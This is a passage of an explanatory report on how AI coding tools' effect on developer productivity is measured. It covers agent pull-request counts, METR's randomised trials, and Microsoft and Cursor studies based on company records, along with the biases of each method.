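| Claude Code | 455,000 | 514,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Codex | 125,000 | 172,000 | 286,000 |
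| Cursor agents | 28,462 | 89,205 | 107,000 |
| Devin | 8,291 | 7,845 | 14,774 |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | 16,869 | 13,954 | 170 |
| Google's Jules | 56,720 | 22,843 | 9 |

According to these counts, developers almost stopped using Copilot's agent and Jules in the autumn. Amplifying says the Copilot decline is real because it counts that agent's work exactly, using GitHub's record of the agent's own account. But even an exact count can miss all of the work if the account's name changes or the search stops working. Amplifying's explanation also describes a halving from about 45,000 pull requests a week in December 2025, which is a much smaller decline than a fall to 170.

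The counts for Jules and Copilot both dropped by 99% or more within four weeks, although the agents belong to different companies and Amplifying's report doesn't mention either closing. As of 24 November, Amplifying's index still listed 93,100 pull requests for Jules and 49,100 for Copilot, apparently over the previous 30 days. For Jules that is about 22,000 a week, the same as in August. Users don't usually abandon a product that suddenly. A renamed account, a change in how pull requests are marked or a broken search is much more likely, especially since Codex vanished from Amplifying's data in November 2025 when a signal stopped working, and came back once Amplifying found a replacement.

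The earlier, slower decline for Copilot's agent, from 45,000 a week to about 14,000, could well be a real loss of public use. It is weak evidence about Copilot's use inside companies, because GitHub sells it to many companies whose code is private.

AI use can also appear to grow when a tool starts signing its commits. Cursor signed almost none before February 2026, then began adding its name and was soon signing about a million a month. It must already have been doing most of that work unsigned, since few products grow that fast.

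Claude Code's rise is harder to judge. Its weekly count roughly quadrupled between June and November, but its share of recent public pull requests in Amplifying's samples rose only from 13.2% to 16.9%. Both can be true only if the total number of public pull requests more than tripled. For all agents together, Amplifying reports a share of 17.8% in a sample of 1,990 pull requests from late November, but 30.1% across 32 programming languages in October. The counts show that agents now do a large amount of public work, most of it marked as Claude Code's, but they are too rough to support claims about differences of a few percentage points.

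### The same 80% with different results

The three June columns show different ways a hypothetical team's AI share could rise from 20% in January to 80% in June.

| | January | June: AI replaces typing | June: AI adds longer code | June: team finishes more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines written by people | 24,000 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 9,000 |
| Lines written by AI | 6,000 | 24,000 | 96,000 | 36,000 |
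| AI share of lines | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Features finished | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Hours worked | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Features per 100 hours | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.88 |

When AI replaces typing, developers spend the time they save on writing instructions and checking the results. When AI makes the code longer, people type as much as before and the software grows four times as fast without doing anything more for its users. Only the team that finishes 30 features has higher labour productivity, by 50%, but AI's share of the code is 80% for the other teams too.

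Productivity can improve even when the number of features stays the same. If the team that replaced typing with AI had finished its 20 features in 1,280 hours, it would have produced 25% more per hour, not counting the cost of the AI, and the AI's share of the code would still be 80%.

### What would make a percentage informative

A company that wanted outsiders to learn something from its code share would have to publish:

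- the unit it counted, and at what point: characters when a developer accepted them, for instance, or lines when the team merged them
- which code it left out, such as throwaway scripts, tests and files that ordinary software generates automatically
- how it treated code that both a person and an AI had worked on, and how often a hand check of a sample disagreed with the count
- the number of lines written by AI and by people in both periods, using the same method
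- the finished features or fixes that reached users, the hours worked and the AI bill

Of the companies here, Anthropic comes closest. It says it counts merged code, and it dates its figures and publishes the growth in code per engineer. For finished work it mostly gives examples, such as more than 800 fixes by Claude in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. That is impressive, but it doesn't show how much more work the whole company finished than in 2024.

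A useful disclosure could be short. The invented team that finished more features could write, "In June AI wrote 36,000 of the 45,000 lines we merged, up from 6,000 of 30,000 in January. We counted lines the same way both times, after review. The same ten people worked the same hours and finished 30 features instead of 20."

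## Experiments that compare work with and without AI

Suppose a software team finishes 20 features in January, starts using an AI tool, and finishes 30 in June with the same people working the same hours. AI might be the reason, but June's features might also have been smaller, or the team might have spent January cleaning up old code that had slowed everyone down. The team's records don't show how many features it would have finished in June without AI.

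In a randomised trial, researchers use something like a coin flip to decide which work is done with AI and which without. The result of a flip doesn't depend on how hard a task is or how much a developer likes AI. Over many flips, hard tasks and enthusiastic developers therefore spread about evenly between the two groups, as do differences that nobody thought to measure. If one group is then faster, the cause is either AI or chance, and the confidence interval allows for chance.

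Comparing tasks done with and without AI can be very misleading when developers choose which tasks to use it for. If they use AI for one-hour tasks and do three-hour tasks by hand, AI will appear to cut the time per task by two-thirds even if it saves no time.

### Choices in designing a trial

Researchers can randomly assign AI use by task or by developer. If they randomize by task, each developer works both with and without AI, so a very fast developer speeds up both groups and a small trial can still be informative. However, each developer has to give up AI for about half of the work. If they randomize by developer, nobody has to switch back and forth, but the trial needs many people. Some developers are several times faster than others, and a small trial could by chance put more of the fast ones in one group.

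Developers in these experiments either all do the same task or do work they had to do anyway. A shared task makes results easy to compare, but it usually has to be short and self-contained so that people new to the code can do it. Employers care about real tasks, but these vary widely in difficulty, which adds noise to the results.

Trials can time the work or count the output. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, criticise trials that count lines, commits or pull requests, because developers with AI may write longer code or split one job into several pull requests. They instead have developers write down each task before it is randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, and then time it. This stops anyone from inflating the number of tasks, but developers can still do more or less within a task,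 and the times must be recorded accurately.

Researchers can't hide from developers whether they have AI. Knowing that they are in a trial of AI may lead developers to use it more than they normally would.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 developers did coding work with or without AI and then took a test of how well they understood it. Those with AI scored lower, except when they had used it to get explanations instead of handing the work over. A trial that only timed the task would miss this difference in understanding. It could matter later, when someone has to repair code that nobody on the team fully understands, though the test scores don't directly measure lost output.

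### Trials of autocomplete

In 2023 Peng and colleagues published a trial in which developers wrote an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot were 55.8% faster, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). At that rate, a 60-minute job would take about 27 minutes.

Becker and colleagues give two reasons for not expecting this gain elsewhere. Unlike in most software work, the server was very basic and developers could see the automatic tests it had to pass. Copilot's model had also probably learned from many similar programs. Paradis and colleagues ran a trial inside a company in 2024, also on a task set by the researchers, and found that developers with AI were 21% faster. The 55.8% gain was probably near the high end of what autocomplete could do.

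Cui and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Developers with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks. Two of the researchers, Demirer and Musolff, later studied how gains shrink between writing code and releasing software.

Gains varied widely around the average. Less experienced developers gained more, and *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study that reviews the earlier trials, reports that senior developers who knew their code well showed little or no measurable gain. Results also varied by employer. In another paper, Cui and colleagues estimate that weekly pull requests rose 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft but only 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

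Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, so the 26% increase could reflect developers splitting their work into smaller pull requests. If developers with Copilot had made each one about a fifth smaller, they could have completed 26% more of them without doing any more work. Splitting seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, because developers using autocomplete still open every pull request by hand. The objection is much more serious for agents, which can open pull requests themselves.

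These trials tested tools that complete lines as someone types, using models no more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The results are therefore poor evidence for or against productivity gains from agents.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR studied how AI affected very good developers working on their own projects. They recruited 16 people who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and ten years of history. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it.

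Each developer listed real bugs and features that needed work, breaking up anything that would take more than about two hours. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After the forecasts, the researchers flipped a simulated coin to decide whether AI was allowed on the task. If it was, the developer could use any tool, or none if it seemed unlikely to help. Otherwise the developer could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete.

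The developers then worked much as usual. They recorded their screens, sent each change for the project's ordinary review, made the corrections reviewers asked for, and reported how long the work took. METR paid them $150 an hour. When they used AI, they mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models in the first half of 2025.

The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI tasks took 34% longer on average, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the forecasts developers made beforehand. After adjusting for those forecasts, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

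The developers did not realize that AI had slowed them down. Before the trial, they forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes 60 minutes by hand, they thought they needed 48 minutes with AI but needed about 71. Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, whose predictions were even further off, at savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

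The developers could generally tell which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Their error was specific to AI, and it persisted through many hours of using the tools on work they knew extremely well. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once, so they can't compare how long it takes with and without AI. Another is that some developers said working with AI was easier, and an hour of easier work could well feel shorter.

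### Why AI might have slowed them down

The slowdown happened partly because the developers misjudged how long their AI tasks were taking. Using AI was optional, so they would presumably have used it less if they had noticed the delay.

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds and found that, with AI allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the output. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They also spent somewhat more time idle.

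Much of the output wasn't good enough for these projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then threw the result away and solved it by hand.

The slowdown was also larger on tasks where developers rated their own prior experience as high. A maintainer who has spent five years on a project knows where a change belongs and which odd line exists for old users, and the model had no access to most of that knowledge. The tools could help a lot when developers were beginners at a task. One developer, who was using Git hooks (small scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. Other findings from 2025 are a reason to treat that estimate with some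 caution, but the pattern matches the larger gains for less experienced developers in the Copilot trials.

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing conclusive on the other ten. Several of the explanations are also objections to the trial.

Inexperience is the most common explanation for the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. This makes a simple learning problem unlikely, though the effect of several hundred hours of practice remains unknown.

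It is harder to dismiss the objection that developers may have done more within each AI task. The AI tasks produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. The extra lines may have been padding, or they may have included extra features or better tests. If they did include these, the developers got more done in their longer hours and the 19% slowdown overstates the loss. Becker and colleagues asked the developers about this, and those who said their AI tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. This is only weak evidence against the objection, since it relies on the same developers' impressions of their own work.

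Some developers also said the trial had led them to overuse AI, but Becker and colleagues found no clear link between that and the size of the slowdown. They found only three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings.

The trial was also small. Its 246 tasks came from 16 people, some recruited through METR's own contacts. The confidence interval extends down to a 2% slowdown, so another 16 maintainers might have broken even. Comparisons between smaller groups of tasks are even less certain, which makes the explanations for the slowdown tentative. Becker and colleagues say their results don't show that AI fails to help most developers, and they expected it to be more useful on new or unfamiliar projects.

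The 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. The 40-point gap between developers' perceived and measured speed is more useful, because many companies still judge their AI tools by asking developers whether they feel faster.

### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). By then many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original 16 developers took part again, along with 47 new ones, whose projects were more varied and included smaller and newer ones. The 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The procedure was otherwise much the same as in the first trial.

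The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Each result on its own is compatible with no effect.

People have misreported these numbers in both directions. The software commentator's post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticizes claims that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, when METR considered the data too compromised to support that. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) says the original developers' result was essentially unchanged. The second error probably comes from METR's notation, which gives the new result as "a speedup of -18%". The minus sign means less time, but a hurried reader could take it for another slowdown.

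The table puts the trials in the same unit, the time needed with AI for a job that takes 60 minutes by hand.

| Trial | Published result | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| One JavaScript task with Copilot, 2023 | 55.8% faster | 27 |
| Copilot at three large companies | 26% more tasks | 48 |
| Experienced open-source developers, early 2025 | 19% more time | 71 |
| The ten who came back, late 2025 | 18% less time | 49 |
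| New recruits, late 2025 | 4% less time | 58 |

The row for the three companies is based on the assumption that developers worked the same hours and that their pull requests stayed the same size. For the METR trials, the intervals are 61 to 83 minutes in early 2025, 37 to 65 for the ten developers who came back, and 51 to 65 for the new recruits. The two ranges for the original group barely overlap, so AI probably became more useful to them during 2025. It is unclear how much of the change comes from better tools, because the tasks, the pay and the group had also changed.

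### How the follow-up became unreliable

METR decided that its own result was probably too pessimistic about AI. The problems began before anyone flipped a coin.

Some developers refused to take part. A growing share said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Those who refused for this reason expect the most from AI, so if they are even partly right, the trial leaves out the developers with the largest gains and its estimate is too low.

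Developers who did join withheld tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. The coin flip was still fair for the tasks they submitted, but the result describes only those tasks, and a few missing ones can change it a lot. For example, a developer might have eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 with AI, plus two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. On all ten, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of two-thirds. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the measured saving is 5%.

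METR argues that the bias is limited because selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. That is true if AI saved a moderate amount of time on the missing tasks, but in the example the bias is large even though only two tasks in ten are missing. However, counting all the time saved on the missing tasks could overstate the gain, because the developer might never have done a task that took 20 hours by hand. Having it done in 2 hours is then worth something, but probably much less than 18 hours of saved labour.

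METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by turning the trial down. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals and that pay contributed. The cut probably pushes the estimate in the same direction, because it made leaving easier for enthusiasts. It also makes the two trials harder to compare, since people who will work for $50 an hour may differ from those who want $150.

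A few problems arose after the coin flip and make the comparison itself less reliable. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the measured time without AI is too short, and the measured gain from AI is too small.

Parallel agents made task times hard to measure in the trial. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on something unrelated while it runs. Suppose two tasks each need 20 minutes of attention and 40 minutes of waiting, and the developer overlaps them to finish both in 80 minutes. Reporting the full hour for each gives 120 minutes, which makes AI look slower than it was. Reporting only the time spent paying attention gives 40 minutes, which is a fair count of labour if the developer worked well while waiting, but too low if they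 spent that time checking messages. The error can therefore make AI look slower or faster than it was, and the researchers cannot correct it afterwards.

Developers also told METR that they chose different kinds of task to suit agents, and that the finished work sometimes differed in quality or in the amount of testing and documentation. It is unclear which way these differences bias the results. For example, the time saved could understate or overstate the benefit of AI, depending on whether work done with it was better tested or sloppier.

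METR calls its data "very weak evidence" of how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025. The direction of the bias is clearer, because refusal, withheld tasks and unfinished tasks all skew the estimate in the same direction.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's published data, found that AI saved 6% of developers' time across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers' forecasts therefore partly predicted where AI would help, which supports METR's view that the withheld tasks were better suited to AI. The developer with the largest estimated gain saved 25%.

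TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the best cases in the data. This gave a saving of about 20%. Some of the assumptions were deliberately generous. TFD picked the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference, and modeled the missing developers on the single fastest one. But the true saving could still be higher, because the calculation includes no tasks like one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, the kind developers said they were holding back.

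### Speed and value in METR's survey

If developers won't work without AI, researchers can still ask them what difference it makes. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. About a quarter were software engineers, more than a third were academics or PhD students, and most of the rest were researchers, founders or managers.

The survey's main innovation was to ask about speed and value separately. On speed, METR asked how much longer the work would have taken without AI, and the median respondent reported being 3 times as fast with it. METR asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The median answers to these three questions put the value of people's work with AI at 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI.

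The gap arises because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. METR explains this in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, published three days before the survey. For example, AI might cut a researcher's weekly data analysis from 40 hours to 30. The researcher spends the other 10 hours building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 50 hours without AI. The team likes the dashboard, but would have given up only about 4 hours of analysis for it.

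| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is the old work? | 40 hours ÷ 30 hours | 1.3 times |
| How long would this week's work have taken by hand? | 90 hours ÷ 40 hours | 2.25 times |
| How much more is the week's work worth? | 44 ÷ 40 | 1.1 times |

An executive could honestly present any of these three answers, but only the last is close to productivity, meaning useful output per hour. METR suspects that people who answer AI companies' own surveys are thinking of how long their AI-assisted work would have taken by hand. That would inflate figures like the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported.

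Value estimates need checking too. METR examined seven respondents who reported a value gain of ten times or more on at least two of the questions. It could see two respondents' work in public and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims that didn't fit what METR knows about agents' abilities. One respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

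METR's staff reported smaller value gains than any other group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that knowing about the earlier trial made their answers more realistic, but the staff may have overcorrected, or may do work that suits AI less.

The respondents may also be unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while the response rate was much higher among METR's staff and contacts. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. People who enjoy AI tools are probably more willing to fill in a long survey about them, which would raise the medians.

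The respondents' answers were fairly consistent, and METR removed only 10 of 359 for too many contradictions. But consistent beliefs can still be wrong. Developers in the 2025 trial forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time and later estimated that it had saved 20%, when it had actually slowed them down. METR's survey respondents, looking back to March 2025, put their value gain at 1.3 times. In that same period, METR was timing experienced developers and finding them slower with AI. The two groups differ, so both results could be right, but a remembered gain from that period is not reliable evidence.

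The typical respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests that respondents sincerely believe the tools make them more productive. The figure is weaker evidence of the gain's size, because METR had Claude estimate the salaries from each person's employer and location, and because most of the value of an employee's extra output goes to the employer.

There is no standard way to convert the productivity gains developers perceive into measured gains. METR knows of only one study that collected both on the same people with the same measure, its own trial of 16 developers. METR also notes that survey estimates have tended to be higher than those from field experiments, though it is hard to say by how much. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a non-randomized study of Microsoft's own records, includes a warning that what developers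 report may not match what they ship. Its review of earlier controlled experiments lists several in which developers worked faster with AI, and a few in which there was no significant difference or developers spent a lot of time checking AI output.

### Comparing two models on one task

METR has also looked for experiments that people would not want to refuse. In February 2026 it listed several options, including shorter and better-paid trials and a return to fixed tasks. The same month, according to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng of METR examined 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by METR's technical staff, instead of running a trial, to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gain. Session records are better suited to an upper limit than to a central estimate, because people give agents the tasks that suit agents, including some they would have skipped if they had to do them by hand.

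METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, reports a pilot in which every participant had AI. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is training an existing AI model further on new examples.

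Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

The design avoids some of the follow-up trial's problems. Nobody had to give up AI, so enthusiasts had no reason to stay away. The researchers chose the task, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best. Because only active human time counts, developers can turn to something else while an agent runs without distorting the measurement, as long as the researchers track the switching properly.

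The 1.8 measures a newer model's advantage over an older one in human hours, but not how either compares with working by hand. The ten returning developers saved 18% of their time in late 2025, which made them about 1.2 times as fast. It would be wrong to multiply 1.2 by 1.8 and claim a gain of roughly 2.2 times, because those developers used other models to fix bugs and add features in projects they had known for years, while the 1.8 comes from speeding up one script.

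That task probably favours strong agents, because an agent can run the script, see how long it took and try again without a person judging whether the result is better. Many software tasks have no such measure, and a newer model's advantage could be smaller on a feature whose users disagree about what they want.

A group can also reach a given level of performance much sooner without producing much more by the end. Suppose the Opus group had made the script 40% faster after eight hours, while the Fable group got there in 4.4 hours and reached 45% by the end. Fable would be 1.8 times as fast by METR's measure, but its finished script would be only slightly better. An employer who needed only the 40% improvement and could then move people to other work would gain 3.6 hours, while one who wanted the fastest possible script would gain much less. Neither calculation includes the cost of running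 the models.

To learn what AI adds on this task, METR would need another group to work on the same script without AI. Eight hours is short enough that decent pay might persuade people to do it.

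## Estimating the effect from a company's own records

To run a randomised trial, a company would have to take AI tools away from some of its developers. METR found that many developers refuse this even for pay. Copilot was already widely used at Microsoft, where Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill work. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026), they argue that removing it would push engineers towards other assistants, and that a trial would measure the effect of losing a tool instead of the benefit of having one.

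Most companies therefore use records they already keep, such as merged pull requests and logs of who used which tool. These records show what developers did with AI, but the analyst has to estimate what the same developers would have done without it. A bad estimate can make the effect of a holiday or a hiring wave look like a productivity gain.

### Before and after

The simplest method is to compare developers' output before and after they got the tool. Suppose a team merges 200 pull requests in December, gets a coding agent at New Year and merges 260 in January, a rise of 30%. If the team worked 17 days in December and 21 in January, merges per working day rose only 5%, from 11.8 to 12.4. Even that 5% might be work that people finished before the holidays and merged afterwards.

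Comparing January with the previous January controls for the holidays, but the difference also reflects a year of other changes, such as new staff, a different product or an earlier AI tool. A longer record helps by showing whether output was already rising before the company adopted the agent.

### Two groups over the same months

Difference-in-differences adds a group that didn't get the tool and uses that group's growth to estimate how much the teams with the tool would have grown without it. Suppose teams with an agent go from 100 merged pull requests a month to 130, while similar teams without one go from 80 to 92, a rise of 15%. If the first group had also grown by 15%, it would have reached 115. It reached 130, so the estimated gain is 13%.

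An analyst could instead assume that the first group would have added 12 pull requests, as the second did. That gives an expected total of 112 and a gain of 16%. Both calculations are reasonable, so an internal report should state which one it uses.

The two groups can start at different levels, but they need to follow the same trend. If the teams with the agent were already growing faster, the estimate of the agent's effect will include that extra growth. The analyst can check for this by comparing the two groups' trends over the months before the rollout.

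Developers without the tool may be using AI privately, which makes the gain look smaller than it is. Demirer and colleagues avoided this in their GitHub data by comparing adopters with similar developers from a year earlier. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that hadn't, and found that the early gains faded.

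### Sarkar's study of Cursor's agent

Cursor released its coding agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. Suproteem Sarkar, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school, used the change to compare 24 organisations that had Cursor with 8 that didn't. Weekly merges rose 39% after the agent became the default, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, and the share of merged code that teams later reversed did not change significantly.

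LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) changes this into a claim that companies using the agent merge 39% more than companies that don't. Difference-in-differences compares how much the groups changed, so merges could have grown much faster at the organisations with Cursor even if they still merged less code than the others.

Sarkar had usage data from about 1,000 organisations, but the 39% estimate depends on only 32 of them. The comparison group has only eight organisations, so if one froze its releases and its merges fell by 40%, the group's average growth would drop by five points and the agent's estimated effect would rise by at least that much. Organisations that bought Cursor early may also have been growing faster anyway.

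Sneider (2026), in *Cursor Enterprise Case Studies*, notes that the data came from Cursor's own platform and covered only 15 weeks after the agent became the default. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, was fairly cautious about the result, writing that there isn't yet "a single definitive metric" for AI's economic effect on software engineering.

Sarkar has since worked with Cursor on a second study, which Melas-Kyriazi describes in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* on the company's website. Developers at 500 companies increased their weekly messages to the AI by 44% over eight months. Message counts measure use, so they can't confirm the earlier finding about output. The 39% figure is reasonable evidence that merges rose at companies that had chosen Cursor, but other companies can't count on the same increase.

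### A comparison built from several groups

Sometimes no single group has followed the same trend as the teams that got the tool, but a combination of groups has. In this invented example, the teams get the agent at the start of January.

| Pull requests merged per day | October | November | December | January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group P, no agent | 8 | 14 | 9 | 11 |
| Group Q, no agent | 12 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
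| Average of P and Q | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Teams that got the agent | 10 | 12 | 11 | 16 |

Neither P nor Q looks much like the teams with the agent, but their average matches those teams exactly for three months. That average predicts 13 merges a day for January, and the teams made 16, so the estimated gain is 23%. In practice, software calculates the weight for each group and a range of uncertainty around the prediction.

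Three months of history is far too short for this. With enough groups to choose from, some mixture will match the teams over a short period by luck and then predict badly. A mixture that has matched them for more than a year, through holidays and deadlines, is much more believable.

### Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and Copilot CLI, which is made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Developers run these agents by typing instructions into a text window instead of using a code editor. Microsoft employees Emerson Murphy-Hill, Jenna Butler and Alexandra Savelieva report the results in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*.

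They defined adopters as engineers who used either tool between 5 and 11 January and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout, excluding those with the highest and lowest counts. For comparison, they randomly split a sample of engineers who never used either tool into ten groups and calculated each group's daily average. The model used 461 days of data, from October 2024 to 4 January 2026, to estimate how the ten groups' averages related to the adopters' output. It then predicted what the adopters would have merged without the tools over the next 115 days.

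The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. An engineer who would have merged 10 in a month merged about 12.4. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% across March and April, but the two estimates have wide, overlapping ranges, so the drop could easily be chance.

They also ran a placebo test, applying the same method as if the rollout had taken place on 6 October 2025, a date when nothing happened. If the method produced false gains, it should have shown one here, but the estimated change was −1.1% (interval −10.6% to +8.6%). The test would probably have missed a small bias, but even if the method overstated the gain by 8 or 9 points, about 15 points would remain.

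The placebo test can't rule out something else that happened to the adopters in January. If many of them had just started on a new product, that could have led them both to merge more code and to try the agents. The non-users may also include too many engineers who went on long leave in February or moved to jobs with less coding, since those engineers were less likely ever to try the tools. Their lower output would reduce the prediction and inflate the estimated gain. The October test couldn't detect this, because everyone in the comparison had to be merging code shortly before the rollout.

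The 24% estimate is for adding a command-line agent to tools that Microsoft's engineers already had. They had been able to use Copilot in their editors for several years, including its autocomplete, chat and agent features. A company starting with no AI might therefore see a larger gain. But the estimate covers people who were using a command-line agent in the first week, so a manager who multiplies 24% by the whole engineering staff is assuming that the reluctant engineers will gain as much as the keen ones.

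### Heavy weeks and light weeks

Another approach compares each person with themselves. If an engineer merges four pull requests in a typical week of heavy AI use and three in a week without AI, the difference is 33%. The engineer's skill, seniority and team are much the same in both kinds of week, so they can't explain the difference, but other things that differ between the weeks could.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues used this method on the same rollout. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in their own weeks without one, and 50.1% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. These results alone don't show that everyone should use the agents every day.

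They treat this pattern only as an association, because weeks of heavy use may contain easier work. Ten small bug fixes suit an agent and produce ten pull requests, whereas a week spent on one difficult design problem might produce one pull request and hardly any agent use. Attendance can also create the pattern. If an engineer merges one pull request and opens the agent every working day, a five-day week will show 67% more merges than a three-day week, along with more days of use, even if the agent does nothing useful. The model accounts for weeks when everyone is away, but not for the hours each engineer worked.

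Heilman and colleagues did adjust for working time. They studied how 16,223 Microsoft engineers used Copilot inside code editors over 43 weeks in 2025, before most of the engineers had access to Copilot CLI. The records included the weekly hours each engineer spent in an editor and in a web browser.

Heilman and colleagues let the data determine how output changes with coding hours, rather than using the simpler ratio of pull requests to hours. That ratio assumes that twice the hours produce twice the pull requests, but in Microsoft's data output rises more slowly than that. If an engineer merges three pull requests in 10 hours of coding and four in 20 hours, the hourly rate falls by a third, and a tool used mainly in long weeks will look harmful.

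At similar working hours, engineers merged 21% more pull requests in weeks of light Copilot use than in weeks with none, 39% more with moderate use and 40.5% more with heavy use. Several checks support the idea that these weeks weren't just busy ones:

- Using Copilot in Word, Excel and other office programs, which shouldn't help anyone merge code, made almost no difference.
- An engineer's Copilot use barely predicted the number of pull requests their teammates completed, so shared deadlines are an unlikely cause.
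- Engineers reviewed more of their colleagues' code in heavy-use weeks, so they weren't simply neglecting reviews to write more.
- The rise was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that changed seven or more files, which is the opposite of what splitting work into small pieces would produce.

The last check is weaker than it looks, because AI can also make pull requests larger by writing more code than the job needs. A bigger problem is that Heilman and colleagues counted the suggestions Copilot offered as well as the ones engineers accepted, and Copilot offers suggestions as people type. A week with no recorded use may therefore be one in which the engineer spent their editor time reading code and wrote little of it. The 21% rise for light use also seems too large to come from 1 to 41 interactions a week. Some of the 40.5% probably reflects the kind of work engineers were doing.

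### Why the two tools differed

Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code, compared with their own weeks using neither. The gap between the two tools is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that Copilot CLI is the better tool.

The comparison left out engineers who used both tools, so it compared two different groups of people. Claude Code had first gone to particular divisions and individuals, whose work may have been different. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers used the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fitted Microsoft's way of working better because a Microsoft subsidiary built it. The comparison also treats one day of use in a week the same as five. If Copilot CLI users tended to open their tool on more days, that alone could produce much of the gap. A better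 test would randomly give engineers one tool or the other, which is easier than taking AI away from some of them. Microsoft has largely lost the chance to do that, because it announced soon after the study period that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose that their employer, Microsoft, sells AI tools, encourages its staff to use them and owns the maker of Copilot CLI. They say nobody explicitly pressured them, but that their position may have shaped their questions, design and interpretation. This conflict of interest is most worrying for the ranking of the two tools, which favours Microsoft's product. Murphy-Hill was also one of the three researchers on the 2025 Copilot study, so the two papers don't confirm each other independently. Both rely on internal records that outsiders can't easily check.

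### Companies that found no change

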